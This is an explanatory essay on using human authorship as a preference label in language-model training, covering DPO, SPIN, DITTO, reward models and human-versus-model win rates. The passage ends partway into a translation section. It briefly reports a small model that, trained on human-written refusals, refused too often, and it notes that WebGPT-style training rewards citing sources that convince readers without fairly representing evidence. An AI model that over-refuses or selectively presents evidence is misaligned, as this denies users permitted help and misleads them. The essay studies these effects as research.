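# Is human authorship a reliable label for response quality?

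## What it means to use authorship as a quality label

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further to make its responses useful. Much of this later training needs labels that mark one response as better than another. Usually a person or a second model reads two responses and picks the better one. Some methods skip this judgment and automatically label a human-written response as better than the model's response to the same prompt.

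An *authorship label* is a training label that marks a response as better than a model's because a human wrote it, without comparing their quality. These labels are easy to produce, since the human-written responses often exist already and the model can generate the other response in each pair in any quantity. The label is correct only if the human's response is better, and how likely that is depends on the task, the writer and the model.

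### Learning from examples and from preferences

*Supervised fine-tuning*, the simplest use of human text, trains a model to imitate example responses. For each prompt $x$ and example response $y$, training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives to $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Formally, it minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the examples. This doesn't require anyone to label an example as better than another response.

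Preference training requires *preference pairs*, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning produces two answers to each prompt and human labellers say which they prefer. These judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is a large part of their appeal.

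To learn from such choices, a developer needs some assumption about how they relate to quality. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and sets the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

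where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the stronger response 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. The model thus leaves room for error, because the better response sometimes loses.

A *reward model* learns to score responses, usually from preference pairs. Developers fit it by looking for scores that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

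*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the fact that, for any reward, the best model under that penalty has a known form: the starting model's probabilities, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. Turning the equation round expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels when the reward goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly:

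$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(x, y_c) - g(x, y_r)\big]\Big), \qquad g(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss is an average over all $N$ preference pairs in the training set. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response, and $y_r$ is the rejected response. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, normally a copy of the starting model. The number $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the model to the reference. The gain $g$ measures how much a response's log probability has changed since training began. The loss falls as the chosen response's gain rises relative to the rejected one's, so DPO makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

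The formula does not record how $y_c$ was chosen. At the start both gains are zero for every pair, so a correct label and a mistaken one carry the same weight. The loss also ignores how much better the chosen response is, since DPO treats every pair equally, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Mistakes about which response is better are especially harmful because the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works, while the quality of the rejected ones matters much less, as Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*.

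### Two ways to label one pair

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes two responses that illustrate the difference. The prompt asks for the most popular way to commute in Southampton. One response acknowledges having no current data, then names buses as the historical favourite. The other gives exact figures: 55% of commuters travel by car, 23% by public transport, 12% by bicycle and 10% on foot.

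Under ordinary labelling, someone reads both responses. That person may be an *expert reader*, who has professional training in the task, or a *general reader*, who does not. The reader might mark down the second response for its precise, unsourced numbers, which Chen and colleagues suspect are invented. Or the reader might look up the travel statistics and find that cars do come first, so the cautious response is wrong on the one point the user asked about. A *model judge*, a language model that compares or scores responses, can do the same job, and Lambert reports that most popular datasets for this kind of training now get their labels from model judges.

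Labelling by authorship involves none of this. The first response is chosen because it is the *reference answer*, a human-written response that serves as the standard for a prompt, and the second is rejected because it came from the model in training, whatever the travel statistics would show. Chen and colleagues applied this rule to 50,000 prompts in the first round of a method they call self-play fine-tuning. Their dataset consists of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated, so the "ground truth" about Southampton is itself machine text, but the labelling rule works the same way. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, built pairs by the same rule from answers that people had posted on Reddit and Stack Exchange.

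Responses can also be labelled by source when no human writes any of them. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. A difference in quality is more reliable between two models so far apart in size than between a human writer and a current model.

In machine learning, authorship used this way is called a *proxy label*. Google's *Datasets*, a unit of its machine learning course, gives the example of a shop that wants to send coupons to bicycle owners. A column recording who owns a bicycle would be a direct label. A subscription to a cycling magazine is a proxy label, since subscribers probably own bicycles but some do not. The usefulness of a model trained on a proxy label depends on how strongly the proxy is connected to the real target.

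A text can be very recognisably human without being better, so the connection between authorship and quality needs checking. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on human answers and used each to score how human a response looked, relative to an ordinary assistant model. On unseen pairs of one human and one machine response, the scores ranked the human response higher in essentially every case. The same scores barely predicted which of two responses people had preferred in three well-known preference datasets. Among responses of similar length, the agreement fell to chance or reversed.

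### Label accuracy is the human win rate

*Label accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the response marked as better really is better. For an authorship label this takes a simple form. The label names the human response every time, so it is right exactly when the human response is better:

$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the human response is better}}{\text{all pairs}} = \text{human win rate}$$

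The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that one side wins. The equation holds for a given set of prompts, writers and models, and it requires a sound comparison of quality. This means at least a *blind comparison*, in which readers judge responses without knowing who or what wrote them. *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional tasks, is a careful example. Experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work and spent over an hour on the average comparison, yet they agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Readers' preferences can also depart from quality in more systematic ways.

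Suppose a sound comparison of 100 pairs shows that the human response is better in 40, the model's is better in 45, and there is no difference in 15. An authorship label that always marks the human response as better would be right for 40 pairs, wrong for 45, and arbitrary for the 15 ties. Tossing a coin for each of the 85 decided pairs would be right 42.5 times on average, slightly more often than the authorship label. Always choosing the model's response would be right 45 times.

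Authorship can be a good label for some kinds of prompt even when an average like this makes it look bad. Suppose the 100 prompts include 50 of one kind, on which humans win 35, lose 10 and tie 5, and 50 of another kind, on which they win 5, lose 35 and tie 10. The totals are the same as before. A developer who applied the authorship label only to the first kind would have a fairly accurate label. Applying it to the second kind would teach the model to prefer the worse response most of the time.

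Published win rates need some care before they go into the equation, because studies treat ties differently. The same 100 comparisons yield all of these figures:

| Treatment of ties | Human rate | Model rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ties stay in the total and count for neither side | 40% | 45% |
| Ties drop out | 47% | 53% |
| Each tie counts as half a win for both sides | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Ties count as successes for the side in question | 55% | 60% |

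The last row is common in work on the economic value of models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for instance, uses a "win-tie rate", the share of model outputs that a judge rates as at least equal to an expert's. If the model's win-tie rate is 60%, the human won the other 40% of comparisons, so the label accuracy is 40%. The 60% covers both wrong labels, where the model won, and arbitrary ones, where the two tied. Their shares are unknown unless the study reports ties separately.

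### Who wrote the text and who readers think wrote it

An authorship label depends on the *actual source* of a text, meaning who or what wrote it. Many experiments on human and machine writing also vary the *stated source*, meaning who or what readers are told wrote the text. The two can differ, and an experimenter can set each separately.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau retold one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation, had GPT-4 write a version of each, and asked 556 people which of the two passages better matched the named style. One group saw the true authorship labels and another saw them swapped. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose each text.

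| | Readers told a human wrote it | Readers told a model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **A human wrote it** | 52.2% | 38.5% |
| **A model wrote it** | 61.5% | 47.8% |

Calling the same passage human raised its share by 13.7 percentage points. Among passages with the same stated source, the model's did better. A third group saw no labels and chose the model's passages 55.3% of the time.

Only that last figure, a human win rate of 44.7%, bears on the accuracy of an authorship label, and only for matching a style, which is what the readers judged. In the truthfully labelled group, the rate was 52.2%. Someone who looked at that group alone would have credited the human texts with an advantage that came from the label. *LLM or Human?* (2026) applies the same separation to summaries of research, telling only some readers about the model's involvement.

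### Reading an odds ratio

Several of these studies report odds ratios instead of win rates. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a 75% win rate corresponds to odds of 3. An *odds ratio* divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. In the experiment with Queneau's exercises, the odds of choosing the model's passage were about 1.60 with the labels swapped and 0.92 with true labels. Haverals and Martin report the ratio of these odds as 1.75. This ratio measures how much the labels changed readers' choices, but it doesn't show which passage readers chose more often.

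Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, use the term "odds ratio" differently. In blind forced choices with no ties allowed, they divide the odds of picking the model's excerpt by the odds of picking the human's. With only two options, the human's odds are the reciprocal of the model's, so the ratio is the *square* of the model's ordinary odds. When expert readers judged how well each excerpt captured a famous author's style, the ratio was 8.16 in favour of a model fine-tuned on that author's works. The square root is 2.86, which corresponds to a win rate of 74%, not the 89% that ordinary odds of 8.16 would imply.

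For overall writing quality the ratio was 1.87, or a 58% win rate for the model. The human writers won the other 42%, so an authorship label would have matched those readers' judgement of those excerpts only 42% of the time. The expert readers had strongly favoured the human excerpts when the models worked from a prompt alone, so changing the model was enough to make a good label poor.

### Three views of the label

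People can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about what to do with human-written responses. Defenders of the authorship label argue that careful human writing is still better, on the whole, than the output of the model being trained, so marking it as the winner gives a mostly correct signal with almost no effort. Critics argue that quality lies in the response itself, so a label should come from comparing the two texts, whoever wrote them. Others believe that a human author gives a text some of its meaning and value, so even a perfect blind comparison leaves out something readers have good reason to care about.

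## The case for choosing the human-written response

Defenders of the authorship label argue that it gets more use out of data a developer already has. Supervised fine-tuning requires prompts with good responses, which are either written by paid writers or gathered from published text. A small model trained on these responses often still gives worse answers to the same prompts. The developer can therefore reuse the human responses as the preferred side of preference pairs, without paying an annotator or running a model judge.

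The argument depends on how much better the particular human writer is than the particular model. When the writer is much better, the label is nearly always right, and paid readers, who sometimes make mistakes, would add little. As the gap shrinks to nothing, the label's accuracy falls to 50%. The developer chooses both the writer and the model, so defenders only need that writer to be capable and that model to be clearly weaker, even if human writing isn't better in general.

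### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues built self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, on this idea. Their starting model had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 conversations. More of the same training did not help: another pass over the data lowered its average score on a set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 57.23. Yet its answers still fell short of the ones in the dataset, which Chen and colleagues call "a persistent quality gap". They proposed to close it in rounds:

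1. The current model answers 50,000 prompts from the dataset.
2. Each of its answers becomes the rejected response in a pair, and the dataset's answer to the same prompt becomes the chosen one.
3. The model trains on these pairs for two passes.
4. The newly trained model answers the prompts afresh, and the next round begins. From the second round on, training also reuses the previous round's pairs, which brings the total to 100,000.

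Chen and colleagues describe each round as a game between two players. The opponent is the current model, which tries to write responses that could pass for the dataset's. The main player learns a scoring function $f$ that gives the dataset's responses higher scores than the opponent's. The opponent then has to become a model whose responses score well, without moving far from where it was. The best such model has the form that appeared in the derivation of DPO, with $f$ as the reward and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict $f$ to $\lambda$ times the log of the new model's probability over the old one's. With that choice, the scorer and the next opponent are the same model, and minimising one loss produces both:

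$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_d,\,y_m)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\lambda\,[g_t(x,\,y_d)\, -\, g_t(x,\,y_m)]}\Big), \qquad g_t(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Here $y_d$ is the dataset's response, $y_m$ is the model's, and $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of the round. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the new model closer to the old one. Since $\log(1+e^{-z})$ equals $-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with two changes. Each round uses the latest version of the model as the reference, and the source of each response determines which one counts as chosen. The loss trains the model to distinguish the dataset's responses from its own, which improves the model only if the dataset's responses are also better.

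Chen and colleagues tested the result on two benchmarks, the HuggingFace Open LLM Leaderboard and MT-Bench. The leaderboard averages scores on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. In MT-Bench, a model grades answers to open-ended questions out of ten.

| | Leaderboard average | Gain in the round | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | | 5.94 |
| After round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 6.46 |
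| After round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 6.65 |
| After round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 6.78 |
| After round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | not reported |

Most of the leaderboard gain came from two tests. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76 to 38.97. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it rose from 43.73 to 54.90. Two other scores fell by less than a point.

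For defenders, the most important comparison is with ordinary preference labels. From the same starting model, DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 reached an average of 61.31. SPIN passed that score in its second round without a judge. What it needed in addition was mainly computing time, with each round's 50,000 responses taking about an hour and a half to generate on a machine with eight graphics processors. The two kinds of label also work together, since the average rose again, to 64.05, when Chen and colleagues ran DPO on the GPT-4 pairs after SPIN's fourth round.

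These scores are only indirect evidence that the labels were right, because nobody compared the two responses in each of the 50,000 pairs. In the Southampton example, which Chen and colleagues use to illustrate the quality gap, the dataset's answer about buses may have been wrong. Still, a gain of five points would be surprising if most of the labels had been wrong. The conditions suited the method, since the teacher was one of OpenAI's commercial models and the student was far smaller.

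The shrinking gains also fit the defenders' account. If the model learned to write exactly as the dataset's human writers do, the two responses in a pair would be interchangeable, and the label would be right in half of the decided pairs. A developer who tracks the gains therefore has some warning that the label is becoming less reliable.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, found SPIN less dependable when they ran it themselves. They started from Mistral-7B, from which Chen and colleagues' starting model was built, and averaged scores across ten tests. The average rose from 48.42 to a peak of 49.33 after the third round, then fell to 48.57 by the fifth. In the first round, even the dataset's responses became less probable, though the probability of the model's own responses fell faster.

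Wang and colleagues blame the loss rather than the labels. SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between two gains. If the model's response matches the dataset's, the difference is zero whatever the model does, and the loss gives training no direction. Their alternative treats each response separately. With equal numbers of dataset and model responses, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_d,\,y_m)} \Big[\log \sigma\big(g_t(x, y_d)\big) + \log \sigma\big(-g_t(x, y_m)\big)\Big]$$

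The first term falls as the dataset's response becomes more probable than it was at the start of the round, and the second falls as the model's response becomes less probable. If the two responses are identical, the terms balance when their probability has not changed, so the model stays where it is. With this loss, the average rose in every round and reached 52.43, a gain more than four times SPIN's largest. Wang and colleagues' method also did better with 50,000 of the dataset's responses than supervised fine-tuning did with 200,000. Since their method and SPIN label responses by the same rule, SPIN's modest result in this run is only weak evidence against that rule.

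### A user's own writing

Human authorship is easiest to defend as a label for quality when "better" means closer to what one particular person wants, and that person wrote the response. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method based on this idea, called DITTO. A user supplies fewer than ten examples of the writing they want, such as emails or blog posts, and DITTO treats every example as better than anything the model writes.

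Their justification is close to a definition. Let $r$ be the reward that this user would give a response, and let $\pi_E$ stand for the user's own way of writing. Shaikh and colleagues assume that $\pi_E$ earns the highest possible average reward, so for any model $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}[r(x, y)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)].$$

The inequality is about averages, so a hurried email can still be worse than a good draft from the model. The assumption can also fail, because people sometimes prefer writing they couldn't have produced. But the claim is much weaker than saying that human text is better than machine text, because it can be true even if nobody else likes the user's emails.

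DITTO begins with a little supervised fine-tuning on the user's examples. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the user's examples to these responses. The process repeats with new responses, while the older ones stay in use. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a user's example with a response from the current model, and 20% compare one with a response from an earlier version. The remaining 10% rank a later version's response above an earlier version's, on the assumption that training has improved the model. On a test of imitating individual authors, with GPT-4 as the judge, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model generated all the rejected responses at the start instead of adding new ones during training.

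Shaikh and colleagues then recruited 16 people, many of them PhD students, to write emails. Each gave two examples for each of two tasks. Participants later made 320 blind comparisons of emails that different systems had written for two new tasks. DITTO, running on a 7-billion-parameter model, won 68.8% of its comparisons, and plain supervised fine-tuning on the same examples won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the examples in its prompt, 46.9% with prompts that participants had refined themselves, and 27.3% with no help. In a separate test, demonstrations needed about a tenth as much data as pairwise preferences from the same person.

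This was a blind comparison between systems. Participants weren't asked whether they preferred their own emails to the model's, and using the label means assuming they did. The best evidence on that point is that participants who chose to start from a GPT-4 draft often rewrote nearly half of it, which they would have had little reason to do if they already liked it. Some of the "human" examples therefore also contained a good deal of GPT-4's text.

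### Labels from expert edits

The label has a firmer basis when the human response is an edited version of the model's, because the editor has read the model's text and changed what seemed wrong with it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 writers with formal training in creative writing improved 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction as they saw fit. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) had written the paragraphs from instructions derived from published pieces, mostly *New Yorker* stories.

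They made 8,035 edits, or nearly eight for each paragraph of about 200 words, and put each edit into one of seven categories. These came from an earlier round in which eight writers described faults in their own words:

- cliché
- unnecessary exposition
- purple prose
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specificity
- awkward word choice
- inconsistent tense

Only 10 edits fell outside the list. In a paragraph about a storm, the model wrote that the rain intensified, "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart", and the editor cut the rest of the sentence after "intensified". The paragraph's quality score rose from 3.3 to 7.0 out of 10 after the edits, but the score came from the same editor.

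The same three researchers then trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) treat the edited version as the better one, and train some of the models on the writers' scores as well. To test the reward models, they had GPT-4o and Llama write 100 short drafts, then generated 20 edited versions of each with models trained on the writers' edits. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a randomly selected edit and the edit with the highest reward model score. On average, first drafts ranked 2.26, random edits 2.09 and top-scoring edits 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers preferred the higher-scoring version 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the two scores differed by more than a point.

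This is better evidence than SPIN or DITTO provides, because a skilled person judged the original text before changing it, and other skilled people later confirmed that the resulting scores tracked their own preferences. But it is not quite evidence for an authorship label, since the label still depends on a reader, who corrects the text instead of choosing between two versions. Developers who adopt it give up the savings that made authorship attractive.

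The reward model also learned something fairly narrow. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a benchmark where a model has to pick the best of four stories. It was right 24% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Published prose against imitations

Authorship is a purer label when each pair sets a published text against a model's attempt at the same thing. For one of the tests in their benchmark, Chakrabarty and colleagues used Synthetic Mirror, a set of 560 pairs built from 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* flash fiction by authors such as Alice Munro, Jhumpa Lahiri and Annie Ernaux. A model first summarises the plot of a paragraph and notes its tone, style and length. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each write a paragraph with the same content in the author's style. Chakrabarty and colleagues label the original as better because of an "implicit preference",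 without having anyone compare the two paragraphs.

The evidence for this label is the writers' standing and the editors' decision to publish their work. That decision carries some weight, since a *New Yorker* editor has rejected a great many stories in favour of this one. Expert readers also tended to favour professional writers over prompted models of that generation. But the editor chose this story over other people's stories and never saw GPT-4o's version.

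It is hard to check whether human authorship tracks quality with a benchmark that counts the author's paragraph as the right answer. The reward model trained on edits picked that paragraph 99.8% of the time, but a high score need not reflect good judgement. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text that does not assess quality, scored 100%, and it did little better than chance on pairs where both texts came from humans or both came from models. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, picked the author's paragraph only 7.5% of the time. Defenders can cite this as a reason to trust authorship over model judges, which often favour machine prose, but that argument assumes the authors' paragraphs are better.

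Xia and colleagues applied the label on a much larger scale, to stories that members of the public had posted on Douban and WritingPrompts. They had a model rewrite the stories and marked the originals as better, which gave about 30,000 pairs. The instructions limited each rewrite to certain changes, such as a new ending that weakens the plot. Because the rejected stories had deliberate flaws, the label is far more reliable here than it would be if the model had written as well as it could.

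The assumption that the human stories were better was checked on only 20 samples, which is few for 30,000 pairs. Even if the human story had been better in all 20, a true rate of 86% would still be within the usual 95% confidence limits.

The finished reward model picked the best of four stories 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, the best existing system tested. This result can't be attributed to the authorship labels alone, because a model judge labeled roughly half of the 100,000 training pairs, and several thousand more were labeled by how many people had read each story.

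### What skilled writers add

The strongest reason for choosing a skilled writer's response is that it can show the model a choice it does not yet make. A judge who compares two drafts from the same model can reward only what appears in at least one of them. If the model opens a story in a certain way once in a million attempts, a judge reading a few drafts will almost certainly never see it. When both drafts are poor, even a perfectly accurate label teaches the model to prefer the less poor one. Chakrabarty and colleagues make this point about ordinary preference training, where annotators must pick a winner even if they would rather have neither.

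The edit data supports this. Although the models had instructions to be original and to avoid clichés and ornamental language, the writers still found plenty of both. Many corrections also added content. Edits for lack of specificity usually made a paragraph longer, because the writer supplied a detail the model had left out.

Choosing the human-written response also discourages stock phrases. When Shaikh and colleagues compared the vocabulary of GPT-4's emails with DITTO's, GPT-4 often used formulas such as "hope this message finds you well", and words like "trust" and "initiative" even in notes to close collaborators. It kept this style even when the prompt included examples of the user's writing. Training that repeatedly prefers the user's text to the model's makes the formulas less likely, because they appear in the rejected text and seldom in the chosen text.

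However, training on unfamiliar text can also do harm. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a small language model to refuse unsafe requests. One used human-written refusals as the chosen responses, and the other used refusals that the model had produced under special instructions. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording a low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too often and lose abilities it already had, while training on its own refusals avoided both problems. If the model had originally complied with an unsafe request, either kind of refusal was the better response, so training could go wrong even when the label was correct.

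Xia and colleagues had a related problem with stories. When they trained a reward model on human stories paired directly with model-written ones, it learned to separate them very quickly and then performed poorly. They attributed this to the large gap in quality combined with surface differences. So they showed one model the human continuation of a story, had it write a new version, and paired that with a version from a model that hadn't seen the human continuation. The chosen text then reflects the human writer's choices, but both texts sound like a model wrote them.

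A more basic objection is that all this evidence concerns expert writers. The writers who edited the paragraphs had studied creative writing at graduate level, and those in Synthetic Mirror include two Nobel laureates. We can infer little from either group about the quality of a hurried forum post. The defenders' own datasets support this objection. In another part of their collection, Xia and colleagues paired human stories with each other and marked the less widely read one as rejected, which gave about 6,000 pairs in which the rejected story was also written by a human.

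Chakrabarty and colleagues likewise distinguish between human writers. They added to their training data 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, each scored 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9, against 4.8 to 6.6 for language models working from short prompts. This ranking partly reflects the scores the researchers assigned, so it is weak evidence that the authors are that far ahead. But it does show that even researchers who rely on authorship first distinguish between writers by quality.

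Defenders can accept the objection without giving up the label, because the developer decides whose writing goes into the dataset. They can make the narrower claim that writers with a record of good work on the kind of task the model is learning will usually write better responses than a clearly weaker model. A developer can test that claim with a small sample. If the human response wins 90% of a random sample of 200 blind comparisons, the label's true accuracy probably lies within about four points of that figure. A sample of 200 pairs is 0.4% of the 50,000 that SPIN labelled in its first round.

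## The case for ignoring who wrote the response

Critics of the authorship label argue that a response should count as better only after someone has compared it with the alternative. Developers could still use human responses, comparing each with the model's and marking it as chosen whenever it is judged better.

The case for ignoring authorship rests partly on developers' experience. Between 2020 and 2023, several developers who had collected human responses for training found that readers liked their models' responses at least as much as the human ones. A label that always rated the human response as better would have been wrong in about half or more of those comparisons.

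### Models that overtook their human examples

Reddit users often add a short summary to their long posts, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 123,169 posts with these summaries and trained models to imitate the summaries. They then trained some of the models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, asking labellers to choose between two summaries of the same post.

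Models trained only to imitate human-written summaries did worse than the people they copied, but models also trained on labellers' choices did better. Labellers preferred an imitating model's summaries to the posters' own in 43% of comparisons. They preferred those of a model one-tenth the size, which had also learned from labellers' choices, in 61%. A larger model of the second kind, with 6.7 billion parameters, was preferred about 65% of the time, even after correcting for its longer summaries. In one example, a poster who was nervous about a first ever date summarised the post as "first date after 3 years in a relationship". The summary by a model trained on labellers' choices correctly said it was the poster's first ever date and added that the pair would be cycling to the beach.

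The posters' summaries were still used in about 28,000 of the roughly 65,000 comparisons that trained the final reward model. Each of these comparisons paired a poster's summary with a model's, and either could be judged better.

Summaries written quickly by Reddit users are a low standard, but Stiennon and colleagues also found problems with news summaries. A standard dataset uses the bullet-point "highlights" on the CNN and Daily Mail websites as reference summaries. Labellers rated these 5.54 out of 7 on average, and rated the first three sentences of the article 6.23, or 5.68 after adjustment for length. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information that was not in the article. This is probably because editors wrote the highlights for people who had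 already seen the headline. The highlights may have served those readers well and still been poor responses to a request for a summary.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared human and model answers on more equal terms. Human contractors and a version of GPT-3 used the same text-based web browser to write answers, with references, to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model learned to browse from about 6,000 human demonstrations. For each test question it produced 64 answers, and a reward model trained on human comparisons picked one. Readers preferred that answer to the human demonstrator's 56% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, so they preferred the human answer in at most 44% of pairs.

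The same model won 69% of the time against the highest-voted Reddit answers, but this comparison is less informative. Nakano and colleagues removed the model's references to hide its identity, yet its style still differed from a Reddit user's. Many questions on the forum also attract only a few low-effort replies.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic chose their writers more carefully, hiring freelancers with good reviews and a record of successful writing work to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. Each model answered the same prompts 17 times, and a reward model selected the median answer, so the writers' responses were compared with a typical model response rather than the best one. Crowdworkers preferred the responses of the model trained to be helpful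 and harmless over the writers' in 56% of comparisons, and those of a model trained only to be helpful in 51%.

Some of the writers' answers had obvious weaknesses. One writer answered a question about fracking with a short reply that included a statistic Bai and colleagues call arguably misleading. They think the model's fuller answer might be better. But they warn that many of the prompts were "softball questions", and they expect a sophisticated human assistant to be considerably more useful than their models in practice.

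A similar finding changed how Meta used its annotators. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company collected 27,540 handwritten responses for supervised fine-tuning. When researchers checked 180 examples by hand, they were surprised to find that the fine-tuned model's outputs were often competitive with the annotators' own. They moved more of the annotation effort to comparing responses and eventually gathered over 1.4 million comparisons. The check was informal and produced no win rate, so it is weaker evidence than the three experiments.

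Current models are far stronger than any of these older models, so a hired writer's answer to a routine question is now less likely to be the better one. However, the old win rates are weak evidence about difficult professional work, where tests such as *GDPval* use better-qualified writers and much longer tasks.

### Why judging is easier than writing

According to the critics, people could train the models to produce answers that other people preferred to human writing because a trainer only has to recognise a better response, which is easier than writing one. *Llama 2* compares this to art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists.

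Suppose a writer's answer is better than 70% of the drafts a model would produce for the same prompt. The chance that it beats all of $n$ independent drafts is $0.7^n$, which is 24% for four drafts and 0.3% for sixteen. Anyone who can spot the best of four drafts, including the writer, will therefore have a draft better than the writer's answer 76% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the drafts differ and that the reader, or a reward model trained on readers' choices, can find the best one. In practice the gain is smaller. A perfect judge choosing the best of 64 drafts would beat a single new draft 98% of the time. When Nakano and colleagues tried this with a reward model as the judge, readers preferred the selected answer only 68% of the time. The reward model made mistakes, and readers agreed on only 73% of comparisons.

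People's writing also varies more than their judgements do, according to *Llama 2*. Even proficient annotators write quite differently from one another, and some of their responses are poor. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the poor responses along with the rest, and the skill of the best annotators limits how good it can become. An authorship label makes this worse because it also trains the model to prefer a careless human response to its own, which may have been good.

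A comparison can also record *how much* better one response is. Meta's annotators rated each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. *Llama 2* describes a reward model loss that uses this rating:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is large when the annotator saw a clear difference and small when the responses were close, so training pushes the two scores further apart when one response is clearly better. An authorship label doesn't indicate which pairs are close, and any label is least reliable on those pairs. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set and 54.7% of the "negligibly better" pairs.

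Judging a response is no longer easy when the reader can't see the error. One of Bai and colleagues' prompts asked for the origin of the word "gaol". The hired writer traced it to the Medieval Latin "gabiola" and the Old French "gayole". The model gave "gaolium" and "gaolie" in an equally confident answer. Bai and colleagues note that the model's answer contained subtle mistakes that most readers would struggle to detect without reference material, and they argue that human feedback doesn't properly penalise errors that subtle.

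An authorship label would probably have been right about "gaol". It can be more accurate than a comparison when the writer has looked something up and the reader won't. The critics propose giving readers more help. Nakano and colleagues required answers to include references, so that readers could check whether a source supported a claim instead of researching it from scratch. But this rewards a model for selecting sources that readers will find convincing, even when they don't fairly represent the evidence.

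### Gold or gilded translations

Machine translation researchers have long used human translations, which they call "gold" references, as the standard for training and testing. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) asked whether these references are as good as the name implies.

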